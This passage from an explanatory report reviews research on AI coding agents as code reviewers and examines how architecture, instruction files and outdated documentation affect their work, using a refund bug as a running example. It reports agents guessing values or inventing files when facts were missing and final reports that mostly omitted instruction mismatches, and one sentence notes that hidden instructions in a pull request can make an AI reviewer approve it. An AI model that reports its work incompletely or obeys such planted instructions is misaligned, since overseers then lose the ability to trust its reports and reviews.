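A model may also be more lenient when it reviews its own code. Shen and colleagues cite research in which AI judges favoured their own output when comparing pieces of text, but neither their experiment nor CRBugBench tests whether models favour their own code in review. Even without this bias, a model can misread a request when writing code and repeat the mistake when reviewing it, as it can when writing tests.

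A reviewer that remembers the correct fix can also be more likely to accept a wrong one. In 107 of Opus 5.5's 270 reviews, its reasoning seemed to rely on memories of Django's official fix. It accepted 71% of the wrong fixes in those reviews and 46% in the others. Perhaps wrong fixes seemed safe because they resembled the official one, or perhaps the fixes in those reviews were harder to judge.

Combining separate reviews does catch some additional bugs. In a test by Yang and colleagues, five combined reviews by GPT-5.6-sol found 70.4% of the bugs that people had caught, up from 65.6%, and 53.6% of the bugs that people had missed, up from 49.0%. This cost more than five times as much. Combining reviews from three different models did no better than combining three from the same model, which fits the earlier evidence that models share many mistakes.

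Adding reviewers can also make each person feel less responsible for the result, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In Stolze and Strässle's survey, eight of 50 software professionals said that responsibility for AI-assisted code had become more diffuse. If one agent writes the code, a second tests it and a third reviews it, people, including the developer who merges the change, may see each step as somebody else's job. Naming an owner for each change is an easy precaution.

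### Should teams stop requiring human review?

Monperrus argues that AI agents should replace human reviewers for most changes. In his view, agents can now find defects, enforce style and spread knowledge more cheaply than people, while human review of AI code gives false reassurance and slows development. An independent agent would review each change. People would step in when the agent's confidence was low or when a change was risky, unusually important to the architecture or subject to regulation.

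Stolze and Strässle's interviews led them to a different conclusion. They describe three layers of supervision: written guidance that shapes the code in advance, automated checks that run on every change, and people who judge architecture, context and long-term maintenance. One interviewee said that any rule that matters should become an automated check, so that people can concentrate on what a machine can't enforce. The study rests on five interviews, one of them with an author of the study, and it describes a way of working but doesn't show that it produces better software.

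The two positions are closer than the title *The End of Code Review* suggests. Both rely heavily on automation and leave difficult decisions to people. They disagree about whether an ordinary feature or bug fix needs human review.

The newer data support much of Monperrus's case about finding bugs. Claude Opus 5 found most of the open-source bugs that human reviewers had let through, and it can review every change without getting tired. His own evidence is weaker, because his paper contains no new data and relies on benchmark scores for writing code, which don't show that a model can judge code. Human review still adds something, because people caught bugs that Opus 5 missed. It may add more in company code, where the models did worse.

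Monperrus's claim that human review of AI code has become a rubber stamp has less support. Yu and colleagues' results fit this claim, but they could also reflect better code. Reviewers in open-source projects have since begun to look at more of the agents' changes, and METR's maintainers rejected many that had passed their tests. Monperrus shows more convincingly that people can't read all the code as fast as agents write it.

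Monperrus suggests reducing AI reviewers' mistakes by requiring several independent agents to agree before a merge. But combining reviews has produced only small gains, and agents repeatedly made the same mistake in the interceptor experiment he co-authored. He also acknowledges that an attacker could hide instructions in a pull request to get an AI reviewer to approve it, a problem nobody has fully solved.

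In CRBugBench, people were noticeably better than agents at catching bugs that affected maintainability, which gives some support to the case for having humans judge design. Monperrus replies that reviewers mostly comment on surface details, and that teams should settle architecture in design documents and separate discussions. Those may be better places to decide on architecture, but somebody still has to notice when a change departs from what was decided.

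The learning that happens in review is harder to measure. Monperrus expects agents to replace it by writing explanations on demand. But Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, who analysed 3,100 blog posts, articles and online discussions, found many developers worried that a team that stops reading its code will lose the ability to maintain it. One of Stolze and Strässle's interviewees said his team had to throw away and rewrite a major feature after AI-written changes built up for months without enough review.

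Yang and colleagues would let AI review alone only for small, low-stakes changes. Monperrus's plan could have much the same effect, depending on how a team decides which changes are risky. Relying on the AI reviewer to ask for help looks unwise, because when it misses a defect, it often approves the change instead of asking. At low effort, Opus 5.5 accepted six wrong fixes with no recorded reasoning. It would be safer to decide when a person must review based on what the code does. The refund function, for example, pays out money, so a person should review it however confident the agent is.

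## Does the architecture of a codebase affect how safely AI can change it?

Architecture probably affects how safely AI can change a codebase, but most of the evidence is about how tidy the code is within files. Agents make mistakes when an edit depends on something elsewhere in the codebase that they haven't seen, and clear boundaries between parts should make that rarer. In experiments, mid-sized models from 2025 broke messy programs more often than tidy ones, while a stronger agent succeeded about equally often on both. Agents that keep extending their own code tend to duplicate it and to concentrate complexity in a few long functions. Automatic checks can keep functions small, but no experiment has yet shown that this reduces defects.

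### One payment module or five copies

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. In a large codebase, an agent searches for the files that seem relevant and works from those. If it misses a file that affects its edit, the edit can look right in every file it opened and still be wrong.

Suppose the shop now issues refunds from five places: the support desk, the returns page, subscription cancellations, lost parcels and the fraud team. Each has its own copy of the faulty comparison, so an agent told to fix the double refund has to find all five. If it has a 95% chance of finding each copy, independently of the others, it has about a 77% chance of finding them all (0.95^5 ≈ 0.77). And if the lost-parcel code sends money without recording it on the order, the other four places will use the wrong balance, even if the agent has repaired their comparisons.

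The shop could instead have one payment module, a part of the codebase that the rest uses through a few defined functions. This module calculates the balance, and only it can send money or change the list of refunds. The other five parts call its `refund` function, so the agent makes the repair once. If the agent later works on the returns page, it must account for `refund` rejecting requests above the balance, but it doesn't need the code that calculates the balance.

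The drawback is that a mistake in the module affects all five kinds of refund. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) describes agents making this kind of mistake when building whole codebases. An agent edits code that every input passes through, usually to add an error check, and the edited code then rejects valid inputs that other features need. Such edits caused 15 of the 27 breakages with a traceable cause when one agent did all the work, and 15 of 22 when a main agent delegated parts to others. In 14 of the latter 15, the agent had run its own tests after the edit, but none used an input that the code now rejected. A shared payment module therefore needs tests for all five of its uses.

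In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) tested how an agent's edits are affected by the shortfall, which is the number of facts an edit depends on that are neither in the agent's context nor remembered by the model from training. They invented four software libraries, so that the models would remember almost nothing relevant, and asked the models to update code that used them. Without the files containing the needed facts, none of the 154 attempts met any of the 12 requirements. With the same facts in the prompt, 299 of 300 attempts met at least nine.

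When a fact was missing, the agents usually guessed a value or made up the file. Some models reported in every trial that they were blocked, and others never did. When the fact was in the prompt, its distance from the edit made no difference.

A good architecture should help by making C smaller, but the experiments barely tested this. In a few exploratory runs, splitting a tightly connected task among several agents hurt the result, while splitting independent fixes did not. The theory worked less well on SWE-bench, where the files an agent had read didn't predict whether it would succeed, probably because the models already knew those projects.

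### What CodeScene's 30% figure measures

CodeScene, which sells tools for measuring and improving code quality, claims in a press release that AI assistants increase defect risk by at least 30% in unhealthy code (TechIntelPro, *AI Coding Assistants Raise Defect Risk 30%+ in Unhealthy Code*, 2026). That claim is broader than what the underlying study, *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (Borg, Tornhill and colleagues, 2026), measured.

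CodeScene's CodeHealth metric gives each file a score from 1 to 10. For Python, the software looks for 25 code smells, such as deeply nested logic and duplicated code, and bases the score on their number and severity. A file is healthy if it scores at least 9, and the study called all other files unhealthy.

The researchers took 5,000 short Python programs that people had written for programming competitions, half of them healthy and half unhealthy. They asked five mid-sized models to refactor each program, which means improving its design without changing what it does. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Code, an agent using the same model, each refactored 1,000 of the programs. The researchers counted a refactoring as broken if the program then failed any of its tests.

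| Refactored by | Healthy programs broken | Unhealthy programs broken | Lower risk on healthy code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 4% | 5% | 27% (not significant) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 16% | 17% (not significant) |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 19% | 28% | 31% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 36% | 47% | 24% |
| GLM-4-32B | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44% | 59% | 25% |
| Granite 4.0 | 54% | 63% | 15% |

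The 30% figure is Qwen's reduction, the largest among the mid-sized models, but the press release presents it as a minimum increase. Expressed as increases, the results for those models range from 17% for Granite to 44% for Qwen, so "at least 30%" is wrong for both reductions and increases. Both columns describe AI's work, with no human comparison, so the study can't show that AI adds more risk to messy code than a person would.

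The difference for the two Anthropic systems could be due to chance, but their samples were a fifth of the size, so the data are also compatible with a real reduction of 30%. Claude Code's low break rate may partly reflect caution, because it often did little more than rename variables and tidy the formatting.

The programs were 60 to 120 lines long and independent of each other, so the result concerns tidiness within a file and provides little evidence about architecture. Few of them scored below 7, so the study did not test the press release's suggestion that the risk is much higher in old systems. Tornhill founded CodeScene and Borg works there, and the press release promotes three of the company's products as the remedy.

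*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) compared six pairs of full-sized codebases. The two versions in each pair had the same architecture and behaviour but very different numbers of warnings from SonarQube, a code-analysis tool. Trivedi and Schmitt work at SonarSource, which makes SonarQube, so they also have an interest in showing that clean code helps. Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version. It passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on the cleaner code and 92.1% on the messier code, so cleanliness made no real difference to correctness.

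The agent did do less work on cleaner code. It used 7% to 8% fewer tokens (the units of text that models process and customers pay for) and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. Most of the saving came from tasks that spanned several modules. In one Java project, the messy version handled hundreds of cases in two enormous functions, while the clean version had about ten named helpers for each function. The agent could search for the right helper and needed 35% fewer input tokens. But in another project, splitting up the code gave the agent more places to read and raised its token use by 8%.

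### What agents do to structure over many changes

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when agents keep adding to their own work, which a study of one task on a fixed codebase can't show. It gave 15 models 36 programs to build in stages. At each stage, the agent received new requirements and its own earlier code, but no memory of writing it. One program searches source code, at first only in Python, then also in JavaScript and C++, and finally also in Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scatters Python-specific logic through the first version has a lot to rewrite later.

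The researchers measured "erosion", or how much of a program's complexity is in functions that are already complicated. The measure uses cyclomatic complexity, which is the number of independent paths through a function. The original refund function has two, one that raises an error and one that pays. Each function's weight is its complexity multiplied by the square root of its number of lines, and erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with a complexity above 10. If a program has nine functions, each with 16 lines and a complexity of 4, and a tenth with 144 lines and a complexity of 12, the nine small functions weigh 16 each, or 144 together. The large one also weighs 144, so erosion is 0.5.

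Erosion rose in 77% of the runs. The average number of highly complex functions grew from 3.6 to 23.7, and duplication nearly doubled. In one program, the main function written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight stages. It handled seven command options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches, where one helper function would have been enough. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed every test at only 14.8% of the stages.

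Average erosion was 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in 473 open-source Python projects. Orlanski and colleagues also report that erosion grew about five times as fast per step in the agents' code, but that comparison is weaker because the steps weren't equivalent. Each agent step was one new set of requirements. For the human projects, the researchers randomly sampled up to 30 commits from each history, so a step could cover a single small edit or the work of many commits.

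Telling three GPT models to avoid wordy and over-engineered code reduced erosion by a third to more than half. Erosion still rose from stage to stage in most cases, and the models passed slightly fewer stages.

Agents also tend to copy the patterns in nearby code. In one experiment in *Precedent or Intent?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the local way of handling errors in all 228 of its working solutions. This helps when the local pattern is good, but at the shop with five refund checks, an agent asked to add a sixth kind of refund would probably write a sixth check.

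Needless edits seem to be a smaller problem. Goel and colleagues found that agents' fixes on SWE-bench Verified typically changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers' fixes, but most of the extra edits were tests and documentation. On longer tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark, about a fifth of both agents' and people's code blocks were unnecessary for passing the tests. On SWE-bench Verified, agents were slightly better than developers at avoiding unnecessary edits under one check and slightly worse under a stricter one, so the comparison depends on how one defines "unnecessary".

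It is less clear whether any of this makes later changes fail. For *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed the bodies of some functions from real projects and had agents rewrite them. Agents then attempted a further task on either the rewritten code or the original human code. Both versions passed the existing tests, but agents did worse on the agent-written version in 12 of 16 comparisons, by up to 13.1 percentage points.

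Complexity scores mostly did not explain the gap. Small differences in how the code checked inputs and handled errors explained it better. The models dated from 2025 or early 2026. The researchers excluded rewritten code that already solved the further task, which may have removed some of the agents' best work. Pan and colleagues, by contrast, found no disadvantage once an agent's earlier code passed all the earlier tests.

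*Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) provides the best evidence that teams can control complexity. Each time an agent changed some code, a tool listed the changed functions with a complexity above 6 and prompted the agent to simplify them. A control group received the same instructions without the measurements. On SlopCodeBench, erosion in the control group ranged from 0.05 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 0.70 for GPT-6 Luna. With the measurements, it fell below 0.01 for all four models.

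Much of the improvement came from cutting long functions into pieces. When the researchers merged pieces used only once back into the functions that called them, 8% to 18% of the improvement remained for three of the models. Shorter functions are often easier to read, but the program's logic can be just as tangled. Chapados and colleagues found no clear change in correctness when they reported both complexity and untested lines, and they couldn't rule out a small loss on SlopCodeBench. They think the benefit may appear only in much larger codebases.

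### Turning architecture rules into tests

A complexity limit applies to each function separately, so a codebase of small functions can still have refund logic in five places. To prevent that, a team needs rules about which parts of the code may use which others. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites an industrial study in which more than half of the rule violations a tool detected remained four months later. Architects often changed the description of the architecture to match the code. A test that blocks the merge is therefore a stronger safeguard than a report that nobody has to act on.

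The shop's most important rule is that only the payment module may send money. A simple test can enforce it:

```
from pathlib import Path

def test_only_payments_sends_money():
    for file in Path("shop").rglob("*.py"):
        if "payments" not in file.parts:
            assert "send_money" not in file.read_text()
```

The test reads every Python file outside the `payments` folder and fails if any of them contains `send_money`. If an agent copies the refund code into the returns page, continuous integration rejects the change before anyone reviews it. The test would fail on a harmless comment that contains the name, and it would miss code that contacts the payment company directly. It also doesn't check whether the payment module adds up the earlier refunds, so that module still needs ordinary tests.

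Dedicated tools build a map of dependencies from import statements, in which each file names the other files it uses, and compare the map with the permitted connections. ArchUnit is a well-known tool for running architecture rules as tests. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (Canedo, 2026) gives an example of a typical rule, that no file containing one service may import a file containing another.

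*ContextCov* (2026) describes a tool that turns written instructions for agents into checks like these. In VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, for example, general helper functions belong in the lowest layer of the codebase. An agent asked to write a function that tidies up file paths might put the function next to the feature it is working on, where other parts can't properly use it. The tool can detect misplaced code, forbidden dependencies between layers, and cycles, in which two parts depend on each other.

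An import map can't check rules that depend on what code is for, such as "keep business decisions out of the user interface". A language model can look for violations, but *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (2026) recommends treating the model's answers as early warnings, because models are less reliable when the reasons behind a rule aren't visible in the code.

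Strict rules can also make a task harder. Canedo cites a study in which adding architectural constraints to the same specification lowered performance by an average of 30 percentage points across seven models. In another study he cites, agents passed 71.8% of complex tasks when the architecture was given as checks they could run, compared with 43.8% when it was given as text. A few rules that agents can run as checks are probably better for a team than a long list of written ones.

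### OpenAI's agent-written product

The most detailed public account of these methods is OpenAI's *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026), which describes an internal product that a small team started from an empty repository in August 2025. Codex wrote everything in it, including the tests, the documentation and the tools that check the code.

The team divided each business area into six ordered layers: types, configuration, data access (which it calls "repo"), service, runtime and user interface. Code may depend on other layers in only one direction along that order. Features that every area needs, such as login, come in through a single interface. Custom analysis tools and structural tests reject code that breaks these rules, and their error messages include repair instructions for the agent. Other rules limit file size and require the code to check the shape of incoming data. Lopopolo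 says a company would normally postpone such a strict architecture until it had hundreds of engineers, but that with agents it is needed early.

The rules alone didn't keep the code clean. Codex copied existing patterns, including poor ones, and for a time the team spent every Friday cleaning up. The team then wrote its preferences down as mechanical rules and had agents regularly look for violations and propose fixes. People can review most of these fixes in under a minute.

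The account's firmest numbers measure the team's activity. After five months, the repository held about a million lines of code, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. The team had grown from three engineers to seven, and each engineer merged an average of 3.5 pull requests a day. The work took an estimated tenth of the time needed to write the code by hand, but nobody built the product by hand for comparison.

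Lopopolo gives no defect rate, no count of failures and no comparison with a version that lacked the layers. His view that the constraints allow speed without decay is an experienced engineer's judgement about a product built with his own company's tool. The team also worked in conditions where mistakes were easier to tolerate. The product's users were hundreds of OpenAI employees and some outside testers, human review was optional, and few checks could block a merge because the team reasoned that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". A wrong refund issued by a shop's software would be harder to reverse. Lopopolo says the team doesn't know how well the architecture of a fully agent-written system will stay coherent over several years.

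## Do comments, documents and instruction files help AI agents, and what if they are out of date?

Accurate comments and instructions can help agents, mainly by supplying facts that the code doesn't contain. General instruction files haven't measurably increased the share of tasks that agents complete, although agents follow them. Agents usually follow out-of-date instructions too. In one experiment with such instructions, agents still fixed nearly every bug, but some first checked their work with a command that ran no tests, and none corrected the instruction. Automatic checks can find some out-of-date instructions, and simple cases, such as a reference to a missing folder, are easy to detect.

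### What agents read and write

Programmers have traditionally written documentation for each other, such as a README file that introduces a project or reference pages that list its functions. Agents mostly use documents made for agents. Gao and Chen (2026), in *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, examined 557 real sessions with coding agents and found 3,033 occasions on which the agent read, searched for, edited or created a document. In 60.5% of them, the document was made for agents. Instruction files such as AGENTS.md accounted for 35.4% of the total, and working notes, such as plans that agents write for their own use, for 25.1%. Reference pages for functions made up only 1.3%.

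The sample included extra sessions from less common agents. Correcting for this lowers the share to about 55%, or to about half if only reading and searching count. The logs also miss some reading. Many tools automatically load the instruction file at the start of a session without leaving a trace, and reading a comment in a source file looks the same as reading code.

Gao and Chen found no case in which an agent explicitly checked code against a document. After consulting a document, agents ran a test within the next three actions 0.5% of the time, compared with 2.2% at other points in the same sessions. A difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the stage of the task. Agents may still compare code with documents in their reasoning, which the logs don't record.

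Agents also write a lot of documentation. In a separate collection of 33,097 agent pull requests, 41.5% changed at least one document. When a pull request changed code and documents in different commits, the code came first 82.5% of the time. An agent that documents its own finished code may describe what the code does instead of what it should do. At the shop, it might write that a refund can't exceed the amount paid, which accurately describes the faulty function.

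### Do instruction files help agents complete tasks?

Companies that make coding agents recommend instruction files, and more than 60,000 public repositories have one. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested their effect by running four agents on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had committed such a file. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Each agent attempted each task with no file, with the developers' file, and with an AI-generated file.

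The developers' files raised the share of completed tasks by an average of 2.4%, and the generated files lowered it by 2%. Neither change was statistically significant, though the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. Generated files also made no significant difference on 300 tasks from SWE-bench.

The agents did follow the instructions. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which raised the cost. With the developers' files, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took about 11% more steps per task and cost about 13% more. Eight of the 12 files included an overview of the codebase, but the files didn't help agents reach the relevant code any sooner.

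*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found no gain in correctness with newer models either, but its experiment had only 17 tasks. Khatri calculates that reliably detecting a difference of 10 percentage points would take roughly 120 to 200 tasks. An earlier study by Lulla and colleagues compared an agent's effort on 124 pull requests with and without AGENTS.md, and found shorter runs and less output with the file, according to *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026).

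| Study | Tasks | Effect on correctness | Effect on effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues, developers' files | 138 | +2.4%, not significant | Cost up by as much as 19% |
| Gloaguen and colleagues, generated files | 138 and 300 | −2% and −0.5%, not significant | Cost up 23% and 20% |
| Khatri, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 53.3% of runs passed without the file, 55.6% with it | Less time in one project |
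| Khatri, GPT-5.5 | 17 | 58.8% without the file, 56.9% with it | No clear change |
| Lulla and colleagues | 124 | Not the focus of the study | Lower median running time and output |

The results on effort conflict less than they appear to. Lulla and colleagues measured running time and the text the agent produced, while the costs in the other study also include everything the agent read. The content of the file matters too. In Khatri's experiment, the file for a compiler called opshin included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With that warning, Claude ran the full suite an average of 2.44 times per attempt instead of 3.67 and finished about 24% sooner, though this result is based on only five tasks. An instruction to run extra checks would have the opposite effect.

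Khatri also checked whether a missing fact was to blame for attempts that had narrowly failed. In one task, the agent had to renew a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that waited for a request to fail and then tried again. The project's general advice on style and structure didn't help with that choice. When Khatri reran this task and another near miss with the instruction file, neither agent did better than it had without the file.

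These experiments measured success with hidden tests, which usually don't check whether code follows a project's conventions. METR's maintainers, described earlier, rejected some working changes because they didn't follow those conventions. Instruction files may therefore help in ways these studies didn't measure. Gloaguen and colleagues advise developers to include only requirements agents need and can't find elsewhere in the project. For the shop, the rule about total refunds on an order is a much better use of the file than a list of folders.

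### Complexity in projects with and without AI configuration

The most favourable evidence for instruction files comes from *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. It reanalysed the open-source projects that Agarwal, He and Vasilescu had used to estimate the effects of coding agents, dividing the projects by whether the repository contained any AI configuration in November 2025. The configuration was usually an instruction file, but it could also be tool settings or a definition of a specialised agent.

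Among projects where an agent was the first visible AI tool, complexity rose by 52.7% in the 214 without configuration and by 26.7% in the 182 with it. Static-analysis warnings rose by 24.1% without configuration and by 14.0% with it. Output of new code grew more in the projects with configuration, so writing less code doesn't explain their smaller increases. Duplicated code increased by about the same proportion in both groups.

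Written rules could have caused the difference, for example by telling agents to run a code analyser before they finish. But a team that writes rules for its agents may also review changes more strictly and test them more thoroughly. Suppose the files have no effect, and complexity rises by 20% in projects with careful teams and by 60% in the rest. If 80% of the projects with files have careful teams, their average rise is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 60% = 28%. If only 20% of the projects without files have careful teams, their average rise is 52%. These averages are almost the same as the real ones.

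The study compares each project with its own past, which removes permanent differences between projects. It can't remove this effect, because careful teams may differ in how well they handle agents once they adopt them. The median project with configuration also had more GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity (174, compared with 55 for the others), and more pull requests (389, compared with 87), although these figures include some projects that had used AI editors first. Teams with configuration may also have used better models.

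The timing of the files also limits this comparison. Only 3.8% of the configured projects, or about seven, had committed any configuration before the month they adopted agents. The rest did so during that month or later, so in many projects the files can't explain the earliest changes in complexity. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues note that some teams may have added rules because quality was already falling, which would make the files look less useful than they are.

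The gap is also uncertain. On the analysis's logarithmic scale, the two estimates are 0.423 and 0.236, with standard errors of 0.118 and 0.077. If the estimates are treated as independent, their difference of 0.187 has a standard error of about 0.14, so a gap this large could easily be due to chance. This calculation is rough because both groups share the same comparison projects. The researchers present their result as a hypothesis to test, and a fair test would assign instruction files to projects at random.

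A separate part of the study covered company repositories, where 73.8% of the configuration files had not changed since their first commit. Some may still be accurate, but the code around them keeps changing.

### A test command that ran no tests

Pyflow, a tool for analysing Python code, has an AGENTS.md file with a command for running one group of tests. The command was correct until 14 July 2026, when the developers moved the tests to another folder. They edited AGENTS.md twice after that without updating the command.

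Mehtiyev and colleagues used this case and two similar ones in an experiment with Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. In the second case, a list of steps for adding a component named a folder that had moved. In the third, an instruction gave the old location of a file. The agents had to fix 22 bugs, most of them small ones that the researchers had planted. The researchers tested each bug with the outdated instruction left in place, corrected or deleted, and repeated every combination several times, for a total of 732 runs.

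In pyflow, the agents typically ran something like this:

```
pytest tests/ifds | tail
```

The first part should run the tests, and `tail` keeps only the last few lines of the output. Because the folder no longer existed, `pytest` ran no tests and ended with an error. But the shell, the program that runs the commands, normally reports only whether the last part of the chain succeeded. `tail` ran without error, so the agent's software recorded a success.

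In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated command, the first check of the fix tested nothing, but the output included a message that the folder was missing. Sonnet went on to run real tests and fix the bug in all 40 runs. It averaged 7.8 tool calls (commands, searches and edits) with the outdated command and 5.8 with the correct one. Haiku's runs varied too much to show a difference.

The table gives the number of runs in which an agent used the old location.

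| Instruction | Left out of date | Corrected | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Steps for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Location of a file | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

An outdated line mattered when the task involved what the line described. Every fix in pyflow ended with a test run, so nearly every agent used the test command. In the third case, no task required the file, and no agent looked for it in its old location. In 12 of 20 runs on the second case, Sonnet followed the outdated instruction and searched the old folder, even though the bug report named the right module.

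Deleting a bad line worked less well than correcting it. Without the steps for adding a component, agents sometimes guessed the old folder from the structure of the code. Without the test command, Sonnet needed as many tool calls as with the wrong command, because it had to work out how to run the tests.

The agents fixed the bug in at least 77 of every 80 runs, whichever version of the instruction they had, so a team that looked only at the finished changes would see no sign of the problem. In the 133 runs in which an agent used an outdated location, only 21 of the final reports mentioned the mismatch. None of the reports recommended correcting the instruction, and no agent edited an instruction file in any of the 732 runs. Agents can edit these files, and they changed AGENTS.md in 692 of the pull requests that Gao and Chen examined, but in these runs they were asked only to fix a bug.

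Three outdated lines are too few to show how often this happens elsewhere. Most of the bugs were also simple, and on a harder task an agent might accept the false success and stop. Continuous integration should catch the resulting fault if it runs the tests from the right folder. Mehtiyev and colleagues also suggest treating "no tests ran" as a failure and using a shell setting called `pipefail`, which makes a chain of commands fail if any command in it fails. They didn't test either measure, but both are easy to adopt.

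### When a written rule contradicts the code

An outdated rule about how to write code, unlike a missing folder, produces no error that an agent can notice, so the agent may obey it. For *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file required one convention and the existing code used another. For example, the file might require `print` for messages while the code used Python's logging system. Claude Code and Codex then added a feature to each project.

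The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices, even when they had noticed the conflict. Xu and Wu then added one sentence to the user's own instruction file that gave priority to the existing code. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and the share of runs that passed the tests rose from 89.4% to 100%. Xu and Wu think the agents had favoured the file because it reaches the model as an instruction, while code arrives as tool output, which models learn to give less weight.

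A written standard that gives bad advice can be worse than no standard. Mehtiyev and colleagues describe an experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues (see the previous section) in which agents chose the better way of writing the code 100% of the time when a written standard supported it, 33% of the time without a standard, and never when the standard recommended the worse way.

The extra sentence works when the code is right and the file is out of date. Sometimes the code is out of date instead, for instance when a team has agreed on a new convention but hasn't yet converted its old code. At the shop, an agent that prioritizes existing code could copy the faulty refund check even if the file stated the correct rule. It would be safer to tell the agent to follow existing code on matters of style, and to stop and report any conflict over what the software should do.

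### Comments that help and comments that mislead

The same line of code can be right or wrong depending on its purpose. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (Vitale et al., 2026) gives the example of a function that sorts a list of words and puts capital letters before lower-case ones. If the team wanted the function to ignore capitalization, it has a bug. Nobody could tell this from the code alone, but a comment can explain what the function is meant to do.

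To measure how much comments help models repair code, researchers collected 116,372 pairs of faulty and repaired Java functions, most of which had no comments. They had GPT-3.5 write five short comments for each function, covering what it does, why it exists, how it works, how to use it and what should always be true of it. They gave GPT-3.5 the repaired version so that the comments would describe the intended behaviour. They then trained two small models to repair the faulty versions, with and without the comments.

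| Model | Exact repairs without comments | Exact repairs with comments |
|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+, trained with comments | 2.78% | 9.80% |
| DeepSeek-Coder, trained with comments | 5.09% | 12.77% |
| GPT-4.1, no special training | 6.11% | 8.63% |

The percentages are low partly because a repair counted only if it matched the developers' version exactly, which excluded many valid repairs. The improvement is probably larger than teams would get in practice, because the comments were based on the repaired code. Comments on how the repaired function works may nearly reveal the repair. But when the researchers removed those comments and retrained CodeT5+, it still made 91% more exact repairs than a version given no comments.

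In the more realistic version of the experiment, GPT-3.5 wrote the comments from the faulty code, and they didn't help. CodeT5+ did slightly worse with them, falling from 2.78% to 2.67% if it had trained with comments and from 3.26% to 2.92% if it hadn't. The refund function shows why. A comment written from its code, such as "Refuses a refund larger than the amount paid", describes the faulty comparison and makes it look deliberate. It leaves out the fact an agent needs to find the fault, which is that all refunds on an order together must not exceed the amount paid.

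The models here are much weaker than current agents, which can also look for a function's purpose in its tests or in the code that calls it. Accurate comments may therefore make less difference now, except where they give a reason or requirement that appears nowhere else. If a team asks an agent to add comments to old code, someone who knows the requirements should read them, because they may otherwise present existing defects as intended behavior.

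### Checking documents against the code

The simplest automatic check looks for references to things that no longer exist. Mehtiyev and colleagues found their three cases with a script that extracted every file path from a project's instruction file and looked for it in the project's current code and history. A path that appears only in the history is probably out of date. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, adapted a tool made for checking README files. According to Mehtiyev and colleagues, the adapted tool flagged possibly outdated references to code in 23% of 356 repositories.

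A team could run such a check in continuous integration, along with the commands in the instruction file. In pyflow, the test command would then have failed as soon as the folder moved, unless someone had piped it to `tail`. This kind of check can't verify that a sentence about the software's behaviour is still true.

In *CASCADE*, Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues (2026) tackle that problem by turning documentation into tests. One of their examples is a function in Apache Commons Lang, a widely used Java library, that checks whether a piece of text starts with any of several given strings. The documentation said the function ignored capitalization, but the code was case-sensitive.

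The tool CASCADE first asks a language model to write tests from the documentation. One test might check that "HELLO World!" starts with "hell", which should be true if case doesn't matter. The real function fails this test. That could mean the documentation and the code disagree, or that the model wrote a bad test. To help tell which, CASCADE has the model write a new version of the function from the documentation alone and runs the same tests on it. It reports a mismatch only if some test fails on the real function and passes on the new one, and no test does the opposite.

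The researchers tested CASCADE on Java functions whose developers had later corrected the documentation. Half of the examples came from before the correction and half from after it. When CASCADE reported a mismatch between code and documentation, it was right 88% of the time, but it found only 21% of the mismatches.

Most documentation in a real project is probably correct, which makes false alarms a bigger problem. In a second test, 71 of 710 functions had documentation that didn't match the code. CASCADE found about 15 of them and raised about 24 false alarms among the other 639, so 39% of its reports were correct. When asked directly whether the code and documentation agreed, the same model was correct in 10% to 20% of its reports, depending on the wording of the question and how much code it saw.

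The team also tried CASCADE on current open-source projects, mostly with an older model. It raised 74 alarms in the nine projects where it found real mismatches. Thirty were correct, and the researchers considered 13 of those important enough to report. Developers have since fixed ten. Someone had to sort through the false alarms, but newer models may write better tests and reduce that work.

Sometimes the error was in the code rather than the documentation. Bogus, a C# library that generates test data, has a function that should return a random whole number between two limits. CASCADE's tests showed that the function crashed when the lower limit was close to the largest number it could handle, and following the documentation led to the repair. An agent told to make the code and documentation agree might have documented the crash instead, so a person who knows what the software is for should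 decide which to change.

The same method could expose the double refund if the function's documentation stated the rule about all refunds on an order. If an agent had written the documentation from the faulty code, the two would match and CASCADE would report nothing.

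## How much checking is enough for a given level of risk?

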